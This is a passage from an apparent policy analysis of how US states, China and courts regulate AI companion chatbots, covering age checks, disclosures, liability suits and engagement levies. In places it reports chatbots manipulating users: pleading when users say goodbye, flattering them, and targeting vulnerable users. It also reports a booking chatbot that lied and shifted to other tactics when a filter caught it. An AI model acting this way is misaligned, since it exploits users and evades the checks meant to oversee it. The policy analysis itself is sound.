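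Some of New York's other clauses are more useful. The law bans unsolicited questions about the user's emotions. Users interviewed by Chen and Hiniker said companions commonly used such questions to prolong a conversation. The law also bans using health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. This second ban would make it harder for a chatbot to learn which users are vulnerable and treat them differently, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

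Colorado's law, signed on May 29, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies may not give minors "points or rewards to encourage engagement", according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The bill as introduced (the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263*) covered only rewards "at unpredictable intervals", so it would have applied to Linky's random card draws but not its daily login bonus. The summary does not include that restriction, and the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) lists streaks and badges among the things the law prohibits. Companies must also take technically feasible measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence.

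The table shows how the three laws would apply to practices that earlier studies found or tested. It is based on a plain reading of the California and New York texts and of Colorado's summary, but courts may read them differently.

| Practice directed at a minor | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it needs the user | Restricted | Banned | Probably restricted |
| "You're leaving already?" | Probably restricted | Probably banned | Unclear |
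| Promising "one more thing" after a goodbye | Arguably restricted | No clear rule | No clear rule |
| Flattery | Restricted if excessive | Banned | No clear rule |
| Rewards for daily visits | No clear rule | No clear rule | Banned |
| Push notifications | Off unless a parent allows them | No clear rule | No clear rule |
| Choosing the version that brings users back most often | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule |

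In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, promising people one more thing kept them in the conversation longest and did not make them want to quit, so companies have the least reason to drop this practice voluntarily. Yet only California's law seems to cover it. No state's rule clearly covers the last practice, which can produce all the others.

A company that still selects for return visits may therefore replace a banned tactic with one that the law does not list. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did much the same when a filter caught its lies. A list of banned behaviors can still help, especially if companies test for each item, but legislators will have to keep adding to it. New York's attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to the state's list without a new law.

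Vague wording creates the opposite risk, that companies will remove harmless behavior to be safe. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's law sets no threshold for flattery, and penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. ITIF cites research by Anthropic in which 9% of answers from Anthropic's chatbot were sycophantic. At that rate, a teenager would get nine sycophantic answers in 100, and if each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $225,000. A court would be unlikely to impose it, but a cautious company might make its chatbot curt or stop serving minors in New York. California's reference to excessive praise is a standard companies could follow more easily, though it is not much easier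 to measure.

### Whether a notice changes what users do

New York's first companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and applies to adults as well as children. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a company to tell the user that she "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's notice requirement for adults is narrower, applying only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so an app that advertises an AI girlfriend may not have to give adults any notice.

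In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts this process. This is a more plausible reason for requiring reminders than user ignorance, since few people who download an AI companion believe it is a person. The notice therefore has to work as an interruption, because it contains nothing the user doesn't already know.

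Telling people that advice comes from an AI seems to do little on its own. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined quarrels, flattery had much the same effect whether the researchers labeled the advice as human or AI. But participants read only one reply, so the result doesn't show whether repeated reminders would weaken an attachment that had grown over months.

The three-hour interval is also too long to interrupt most sessions. Suppose a woman opens an app at ten in the evening, intending to stop at eleven, but continues until half past one. New York's reminder would appear at one o'clock and prevent at most 30 of her 150 extra minutes, while a prompt at eleven could prevent all of them.

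A notice might do more if it corrected something a user had misjudged, such as how much sleep she loses by chatting late. She already knows that the chatbot is artificial, but she may not have noticed that she has slept less than six hours every night she chatted past midnight. None of the three states requires this kind of notice, and to provide it, a company would have to collect data that many users would rather keep private.

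ITIF also doubts that warnings work, and compares them to the cookie banners that most people click through without reading. Chatbot companies can measure how users respond to a notice, so a company that profits from use could test several lawful versions and keep the one that reduces use the least.

There is better evidence for limits that people choose for themselves. In Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, most people who got a time-limit tool kept using it, and the group spent less time on its apps. Most could not override a limit immediately, which probably helped. States could require companies to offer adults a similar tool for chatbots. JCOTS recommends laws that give users choices and privacy-respecting defaults, and a voluntary limit fits that principle. It would help people who plan to talk for one hour a night and end up talking for four, without restricting anyone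 who wants to talk that long. The social media result may not carry over to chatbots, but a company could test this in a few weeks.

### What companies must measure and report

From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*, an analysis of a related bill. The report must include the number of times they referred users to crisis services. This number may mislead people who use it to compare chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 suicidal users, and one detects and refers 900 of them while the other detects and refers 300. The more careless company would report a third as many referrals and appear to have fewer users in crisis.

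SB 1119 goes further and requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and document both. The harms covered include severe psychological harm, but only if it is foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". That standard could miss a chatbot that is safe for most children but harms a vulnerable few. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but the legislature dropped that duty, as successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show.

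Independent auditors must check compliance, starting by 2029 for existing chatbots. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That threshold is several times the projected 2025 revenue of all companion apps combined, so a company that makes only companion apps will almost certainly be exempt. Until then, the audits will apply to companies the size of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Full reports stay confidential, but the companies must publish summaries, and the attorney general can obtain a full report for cause.

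Neither SB 1119 nor New York's new law expressly requires companies to disclose what they train their chatbots to maximize. A useful disclosure would list the signals that go into the reward model, the measures the company uses to decide which version to release, and any effect on late-night use or wellbeing that it found in A/B tests. Most users would never read the disclosure, but auditors, researchers and courts would, and it could settle questions that they now rely on leaks to answer.

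Such a rule would need careful drafting, because a company could answer a question about session length truthfully and reveal little. OpenAI's pledge that it does not optimize for time spent, for example, appears compatible with tracking how often people return. A chatbot can also learn to flatter from people paid to judge its answers, even if the company has no engagement target. Results from live tests would therefore be more informative than a list of goals. Companies would object that both are trade secrets, but SB 1119 already addresses this for audits by letting auditors see documents under confidentiality rules.

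### What happened when China regulated dependence

China's rules go further than those of the American states because they cover emotional dependence among adults as well as children. Five state agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. According to *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the measures forbid companies to induce emotional dependence or to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They also require notice before a service ends and govern how companies let users copy their data.

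Around the time the rules took effect, three large companies withdrew the characters that users had created on their general chatbots. Tencent closed the feature on Yuanbao on June 30, and ByteDance and Alibaba did the same on Doubao and Qianwen in July. ByteDance let Doubao users view and save their histories until October 15, but Alibaba told Qianwen users to copy what they wanted before the shutdown. News of the Doubao and Qianwen closures had appeared by July 4, so some users had less than two weeks to prepare.

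Several dedicated companion apps stayed open. Maoxiang added reminders every two hours and blocked some interactions for minors. Xingye asked minors for a guardian's details and restricted their access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A plausible explanation is that companions were a small part of the general chatbots' business and not worth the legal risk, while the specialist apps had nothing else to sell. If so, the rules moved attached users toward the companies with the strongest incentive to keep them attached. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove the rules caused the closures.

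The study covered 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Users exchanged advice on saving conversations, moved to other apps, or rebuilt their characters on their own computers, which took equipment and skills that not everyone had. Saving the conversations often failed to bring back what users valued, because a new model given the old transcripts did not always talk like the same companion. The study shows that a rule against dependence can do the most harm to people who are already dependent. It can't show whether users were better or worse off overall, because people who felt relieved to be free of a chatbot may not have posted.

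The European Union's main rule is closer to the American notices. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This exception may cover companion apps. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for the requirement. The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, which could address engagement more directly.

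### Age checks, lost benefits and conflicting rules

A rule that protects only minors requires companies to find out which users are minors. Under New York's law, companies must treat every user as a possible minor until they establish otherwise, and they cannot rely on the user's word alone. They must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that needs no government ID or preserves anonymity, and must delete the data afterward. ITIF objects that such checks burden every adult to identify children. It prefers a setting that parents switch on once on a child's device, so that the device signals to apps that the user is underage.

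Software can estimate age from a face, and ITIF cites a 99.3% positive rate for one such service, Yoti, on 13- to 17-year-olds. But the burden on adults depends on how many the software mistakes for children. If it were wrong about 5% of 10 million adults, 500,000 would have to prove their age or accept a child's version. California's approach intrudes less on privacy because companies can rely on age information from the operating system or app store. A company that can't or won't determine age may instead apply the child protections to everyone.

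ITIF also argues that bans and strict limits deprive young people of help. It says that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that chatbots are available at any hour. A teenager who can't safely talk to her parents about her sexuality may have good reason to talk to a chatbot. This is a strong objection to an outright ban but a weaker defense of current companion apps, since they handled adolescent emergencies far worse than general-purpose chatbots in the test that JCOTS cites.

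ITIF overstates the evidence that users want flattery. It cites the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues as proof that users prefer sycophantic chatbots, and concludes that removing the flattery would remove the reason many people use them. But that study compared flattery with disapproval, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to an extra-flattering one. Even if users enjoy flattery, that doesn't settle whether to limit it if it harms other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

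Children can evade time limits by opening second accounts or borrowing a parent's. ITIF expects First Amendment lawsuits because the limits restrict access to speech, and it would leave limits to parents. SB 1119 comes fairly close to that position by letting parents change every default, but a child whose parents never link an account keeps the two-hour limit whatever her needs.

Differences among state laws raise compliance costs. A tutoring chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I'm your teacher" could violate New York's ban on claiming a professional relationship, while California has no identical clause. Parsons (2026) explains in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* that companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements. This may be partly why OpenAI supported a law that restricts its own product. Following the strictest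 state's law everywhere would be simpler, but it would let one legislature decide how chatbots talk to teenagers across the country.

### Approval before release, and recall afterward

Some critics want regulators to treat companion chatbots like medicines. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) points out that American drug developers must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it, while software companies can release a product first and learn about the damage later. It says the process takes about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes approval before release for AI companions, along with a power to recall those already on the market.

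The economic argument for banning manipulative features is that a company that gives them up alone loses business to rivals that keep them. Suppose two apps each earn $9 million a year without such a feature. If only one adds it, that app earns $11 million and its rival earns $5 million. If both add it, each earns $8 million, because neither gains users from the other and both pay for the extra computing. Each app earns more by adding the feature whatever its rival does, so both add it and earn $1 million a year less than they would under a ban.

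This argument fits some features better than others. A company might gain by dropping tactics that make users want to quit, such as having the chatbot say it needs them, even if its rivals kept those tactics. The race is more likely over features that users don't resent, such as a promise of one more thing. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of a race toward more flattery.

Approval would be hard to apply to a product that changes so often. Meta built 15 versions of its character model in little more than a year, and by the time a seven-year process approved one, nobody would still be using it. Nearly every model might pass a faster trial. Kirk and colleagues' warmest chatbots had no measurable effect on average emotional health after four weeks, so they could pass a test of average harm. A trial of ordinary size would not reliably detect a crisis that affects one user in 10,000.

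Recall deals better with rare harms because regulators can act on what they learn after release. It can also be quick. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within four days of starting to release it, though it acted voluntarily and under public pressure. Brookings says most recalls in other industries are also voluntary, and argues that the threat of a compulsory recall makes companies test more carefully.

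Brookings also describes proposed bans on AI companions for minors as effectively recalls, but the comparison is loose. A recalled car can return to the road once the maker fixes the brakes, while the GUARD Act would keep minors off AI companions no matter how safe a company made them. A true recall needs a standard that a redesigned chatbot could meet, such as a limit on how often it pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye.

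A regulator that recalls a chatbot also needs a plan for its users. The owner of a recalled car can usually drive another one, but China's withdrawals suggest that an attached user may not accept a substitute for her companion. The regulator could reduce this harm by ordering the company to change the harmful behavior while keeping the character, or by requiring several months' notice before a shutdown and a usable copy of the user's data. If the chatbot is encouraging suicide, the regulator would have to shut it down at once and arrange help for the users who lose it.

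## Making companies pay through liability

Bans and notices work only if legislators can tell in advance which chatbot behavior is harmful. Liability leaves more of that judgment to the company. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for that harm and to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

### What a company does when it expects to pay

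Suppose a companion app would do $10 million of harm a year if its maker took no precautions. Stopping the characters from pleading when users say goodbye would cost $1 million and prevent $4 million of harm. Showing a prompt at a bedtime the user has chosen would cost $2 million and prevent another $3 million. Ending every session after 30 minutes would cost $5 million and prevent another $2 million.

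| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Company pays under strict liability | Company pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| No pleading | $1m | $6m | $7m | $7m |
| No pleading, bedtime prompt | $3m | $3m | $6m | $3m |
| All three | $8m | $1m | $9m | $8m |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

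*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. The bedtime prompt costs $2 million and prevents an expected $3 million of harm, so a careful company would add it. The session limit costs more than it prevents, so a careful company could leave it out.

Both rules lead the company to take the same two precautions. The company pays the remaining $3 million under strict liability, but users and their families bear it under negligence.

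Suppose the careful company retrains its chatbot to increase engagement, use rises by half, and the remaining harm grows from $3 million to $4.5 million. Under strict liability, it would retrain only if the extra use earned more than $1.5 million. Under negligence, it would pay nothing for the extra harm unless a court treated the retraining itself as careless. The economist Steven Shavell described this weakness in 1980, explaining that negligence does more to control how carefully people do something than how much they do it.

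American law nominally holds companies strictly liable for defective products, but many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer alternative. This test is close to Hand's formula, so the two rules differ less in practice than in the table.

### Where the incentive weakens

People rarely sue over small losses. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overusing social media costs the average American user only about $80 a year, too little for a lawyer to take the case. A class action can combine many small claims if they have enough in common, but that is hard to show when one person loses sleep over an app and another loses a friendship. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without assembling a class, and they have brought some of the largest cases.

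A second difficulty is proving cause. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose 100 of every million users would have a breakdown this year anyway, and a chatbot adds 40. The chance that it caused any particular breakdown is 40 in 140, or 29%. If courts had only these statistics, all 140 people would lose and the company would pay nothing. If the chatbot added 120 breakdowns, the chance would be 55%. All 220 people could then win, and the company would pay for 100 breakdowns it had not caused. Transcripts give courts better evidence, but mainly about what a chatbot said in a crisis, so they are less help to someone who slowly stopped seeing her friends.

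Users also contribute to the harm. In many states, if a jury puts 40% of the blame on a user, her damages fall by 40%. This gives her a reason to take care, which is sensible if she could easily have avoided the harm by turning off notifications. It makes less sense if the company trained its chatbot to cause her lapse, because the company then owes less in damages when that training works.

A plaintiff who wins may still recover too little to deter the company. If one in ten injured people sues successfully and each recovers only her own loss, the company pays for about a tenth of the harm. Courts would have to multiply each award by ten to restore the company's incentive to prevent harm. Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, can make up part of the difference. Delay is harder to fix, since a verdict may arrive a decade after the design decision, when the managers who made it have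 collected their bonuses and left.

### From infinite scroll to a verdict

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online companies from liability for what other people post. It defeated many suits against social networks. In 2021, however, a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed. The court allowed the suit because it concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had posted.

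The plaintiffs in *K.G.M. v. Meta* applied this reasoning to engagement. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, blamed the platforms for an addiction that began in her childhood and for making her psychological problems worse. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to get around Section 230. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. According to MLex, the jurors deliberated for nine days and split ten to two.

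They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each. If every award were twice the compensation, as this one was, the companies would pay the full cost of such injuries only if about half of the people with similar injuries sued and won. Thousands of similar suits are pending, so the number of claims could matter more than the size of this award. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of almost $400 billion in theoretical liability across the companies.

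In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Meta's design features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." Godoy reported for Reuters that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Both companies appealed in July. If the appeals court decides that a feed's design can't be separated from the posts in it, many similar cases could fail.

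School districts are also suing, and the harm they claim is closer to an externality in the strict sense, because schools are not party to their pupils' agreements with Instagram. No federal jury has heard this argument. All four companies settled the first federal test case by May, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, expected the next one, from Tucson, in January 2027.

### What Meta's payments deter

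Attorneys general from across the country sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta agreed to settle eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms, which needed court approval. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either.

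Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can continue their own suits. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes roughly $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on comparable duties and payments, in which case its daily limit would also tighten to one hour. A company that restricts teenagers when its rivals don't may lose them to those rivals, and this arrangement addresses that problem. Some of the conditions would lapse if a large new competitor appeared, but only if its app worked much like the existing platforms. A companion chatbot that drew teenagers away from Instagram probably wouldn't count.

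The payments in Meta's teen safety settlement will not rise if teenagers spend more time on Instagram next year, or fall if fewer of them come to harm. In that respect they differ from a tax on usage or harm, though *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) compares them to a tax. Once the settlement takes effect, any further change in Meta's behavior has to come from the time limits, the outside auditor and the threat of new suits. The payments can still deter other companies that expect to face similar claims. Techopedia cites a Reuters report that Meta's shares rose 2.3% on the news, which suggests investors had feared something worse.

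New Mexico sued separately, and the penalties it won varied widely. A jury imposed $375 million in March for hiding harms to children's mental health and safety, and in August a judge added $567 million to repair the damage. According to Radsch's *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design*, this appears to be the first time a court has found a platform to be a public nuisance, a legal category for harm to a whole community. Then in October, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). That is around $12,000 for each resident of the state, and more than Meta agreed to pay the whole coalition. The conduct was different, but no plausible difference in harm explains the gap. A company could learn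 little from these figures about what a design decision might cost it, except that the amount could be enormous.

### Families against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that its app was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's conversations. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas expressed in it.

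*Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, says that the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death. After the suits began, Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations. Senators were also investigating the company, so the suits may not be the only reason for these changes, but the changes are at least consistent with liability pushing companies to make their products safer.

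Character.AI then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, so ten awards the size of K.G.M.'s could have used up most or all of them. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and attributed its failure to high development costs. Lawsuits alone therefore do not explain the bankruptcy.

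The bankruptcy shows why liability can fail to deter a small company. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", with a hearing scheduled for December 3 and 4. A buyer on those terms would get the technology without the old claims, and people still owed damages would generally have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors.

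A company that owns $50 million can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to prefer a design that might do $50 million of harm over one that might do $500 million. Most companion apps are far smaller than Character.AI. Claypool's figures imply an average annual revenue of about $356,000, so one award like K.G.M.'s would equal nearly 17 years of sales. Lawmakers could require companies that run companion apps to carry liability insurance, as they do for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how an app was trained and to charge more for a risky one.

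OpenAI can pay much larger awards. Adam Raine's parents sued it in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had designed the product to foster psychological dependency. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide to increase engagement. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

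Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four on October 14, 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have combined many of these cases in one coordinated proceeding (No. 5431). This lets one judge decide questions the cases share, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product. Judge Kuhl decided shared questions in the same way for many of the social media cases.

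### The states' complaints against OpenAI

Also on October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, and its suit also names Sam Altman (Calvert, 2026, *Why Regulate Chatbots?*). The eight later complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight independent findings.

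The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The harms they list include encouragement of suicide and violence, reinforcement of delusions, and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that an agreeable, seemingly compassionate chatbot wins people's trust, which leads them to spend more time with it.

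OpenAI disputes these allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would add more. OpenAI also said it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

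Some published evidence helps the states show motive. OpenAI has acknowledged that it released a flattering version of GPT-4o after users in a test liked it, despite its own testers' doubts. The claim that flattery builds dependency has less support, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the extra-flattering chatbot. Internal tests comparing how often people returned to more and less flattering versions would be much better evidence, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can get them.

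A consumer-protection case avoids some of the trouble with causation. A state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular teenager's death. It can also act for users whose individual losses are too small to sue over. But the penalty is for selling something different from what was promised, so a company can avoid it either by making its chatbot safer or by promising less. A company that advertised its companion as thrilling and hard to put down, and never mentioned safety, might be less exposed to this claim than OpenAI, which has publicly pledged not to optimize for time spent.

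The Federal Trade Commission has similar powers at the national level. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission issued the orders to begin a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it asked for much of the information that Character.AI and others have kept private.

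### How the defenses apply to a chatbot

Section 230 protects chatbot companies less clearly than it protects social networks, because it covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot composes its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A company could argue that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's own words. This argument is most plausible for an app where users create the characters. If a character threatens suicide because another user wrote it that way, the company is partly hosting someone else's work.

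Free speech is the more serious defense. K.G.M.'s lawyers could point to autoplay and an endless feed without discussing any posts. But a chatbot may keep someone up with a sentence, such as a plea not to leave, and a jury can't ignore content that is itself the alleged defect. Plaintiffs have a stronger case when they challenge notifications, rewards for daily visits, or the decision to release whichever version brought back the most users. A company makes that last decision before the chatbot says anything to the user, so a court could treat it as conduct rather than speech. The company would reply that choosing what its product says is also expression, like an editor's choices.

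The California jury in K.G.M. had to find only that the design was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, not the sole cause. ABC News reports that Meta responded to the verdict by calling teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denying that anyone could trace it to one app. That is hard to dismiss as a claim about teenagers on average, but the jury was deciding one person's case.

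A company that raises the misuse defense argues that it should not pay when someone uses its product in a forbidden way, as OpenAI did against the Raines. But courts generally expect manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. After publishing its own estimate of suicidal conversations in October 2025, OpenAI would struggle to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable. Adam Raine had died six months earlier, so his parents would need evidence of what OpenAI knew by the time of his death.

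### Writing a duty of care into law

Some advocates want Congress to settle these questions by statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and says that large AI companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to contact people unprompted to get more of them to come back.

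The proposed statute would add to negligence law, which already requires reasonable care in many situations. Plaintiffs would no longer have to argue in each state that a chatbot company owes its users a duty. Regulators could act before anyone was hurt, which matters most when a company is too small to pay damages afterward. Mandatory tests would also give plaintiffs strong evidence if a company found that its new version was keeping teenagers up at night and released it anyway.

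The main objection is that "reasonable care" is vague, and companies may respond by withdrawing useful services. Suppose a late-night support feature is worth $400,000 a year to its users, earns the company $50,000 after costs, and does $100,000 of harm even with every sensible precaution. The feature has a net benefit of $350,000. Under strict liability, the company would lose $50,000 and shut it down, because it pays for all the harm but collects only a small part of the benefit. A clear negligence rule would keep the feature running, since a careful company would owe nothing. But if the company thinks a jury is 60% likely to call its precautions inadequate, it expects to pay $60,000 and shuts the feature down anyway.

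Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for minors could be an example of this. The ban protected teenagers from harmful conversations but also ended any good ones, and nobody outside the company knows the proportion of each. The objection is weaker for features that offer users little. Users lose almost nothing if fear of a lawsuit leads a company to stop its characters from begging them to stay.

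A statute could reduce the uncertainty by specifying which tests a careful company must run and giving a defense to companies that run them and act on the results. For this to work, the tests would have to cover how long and how late minors use the chatbot and what it does when they try to leave, as well as whether it says anything dangerous.

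## Levies on engagement, advertising or measured harm

Under a levy, a company pays continuously for each unit of something the government counts, and nobody has to prove who was hurt. A liability suit addresses one person's injury, often years after it happened. A levy is more predictable than a lawsuit, but the government has to choose the unit and the rate in advance.

### How high the charge should be

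Belgroun and colleagues, who favor a levy on platforms that capture attention, state the standard rule:

*T* = SMC − PMC, both measured at the efficient quantity

Here *T* is the levy per unit, SMC is the social marginal cost and PMC is the private marginal cost. In the brickworks example, the gap was $4 for every load, so it could be measured at any level of output. When harm grows with use, the size of the levy depends on where the gap is measured. Suppose that, for a user of a free chatbot, the value of another hour falls steadily from $4 at the start of an evening to nothing after four hours, while the uncounted harm from another hour rises steadily from nothing to $4. Without a levy, she stops after four hours. She should stop after two, when another hour is worth $2 and does $2 of uncounted harm, and a levy of $2 an hour would get her to do so. A regulator who measured the harm at her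 actual four hours would set the levy at $4 an hour, which would stop her from using the chatbot at all.

What the government taxes matters at least as much as the rate, because a company will look for the cheapest way to reduce whatever is taxed.

| Levy base | An easy way for a chatbot company to pay less | Likely effect on an attached subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | Sell subscriptions instead | None |
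| Number of users | Drop people who seldom use the chatbot | None, or more pressure to spend |
| Tokens (the fragments of words that models process) | Give shorter replies | Little |
| Time above a threshold | Stop prompting people who are near the threshold | Less use, whether harmful or helpful |
| Share of replies that count as harmful | Remove harmful replies or add harmless ones | Depends on what the measure can detect |

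### Advertising revenue

The economist Paul Romer proposed a progressive tax on revenue from digital ads shown in the United States. A company would pay nothing on its first $5 billion a year and more than 70% on anything above $60 billion. At $60 billion it would owe roughly $22 billion. It could save all of that by switching to subscriptions, or $12 billion by splitting into two equal companies. Romer wants companies to avoid the tax in these ways. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, prefer a flat 50% tax that starts at $500 million a year. They would leave subscription income untaxed because they too want to change the business model rather than raise money.

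Neither tax would apply to most of the chatbots that worry critics. If OpenAI sustained its December rate of $3 billion a year in ad revenue, it would owe nothing under Romer's schedule and at most $1.25 billion under Acemoglu and Johnson's, assuming their tax applies only to revenue above the threshold. Companion apps would owe nothing under either. Their projected revenue for 2025 was about $120 million in total, so they would fall below both thresholds even if one company owned them all and every dollar came from ads.

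Popa-Wyatt objects to taxing ad revenue because it is only a proxy for harm. A platform that earns less from ads would pay less tax even if it did just as much damage, and it could do more damage on the same revenue without paying more. The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because a company that switches from ads to flat fees loses its reason to keep a user up until two in the morning but still profits if she can't bear to cancel. A heavy tax on ads would also threaten the free service they fund.

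### Time above a threshold

Carnovale and Ramirez (2022), in *Online Platforms & Mental Health*, argue that the underlying problem is overuse that platforms induce. Their levy, as Belgroun and colleagues set it out, adds up a charge for each of a platform's *N* users:

*T* = *t*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *t*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *t*(*x*<sub>*N*</sub>)

*t*(*x*) = 0 if *x* is below the threshold *x̄*, and *f*(*x* − *x̄*) otherwise

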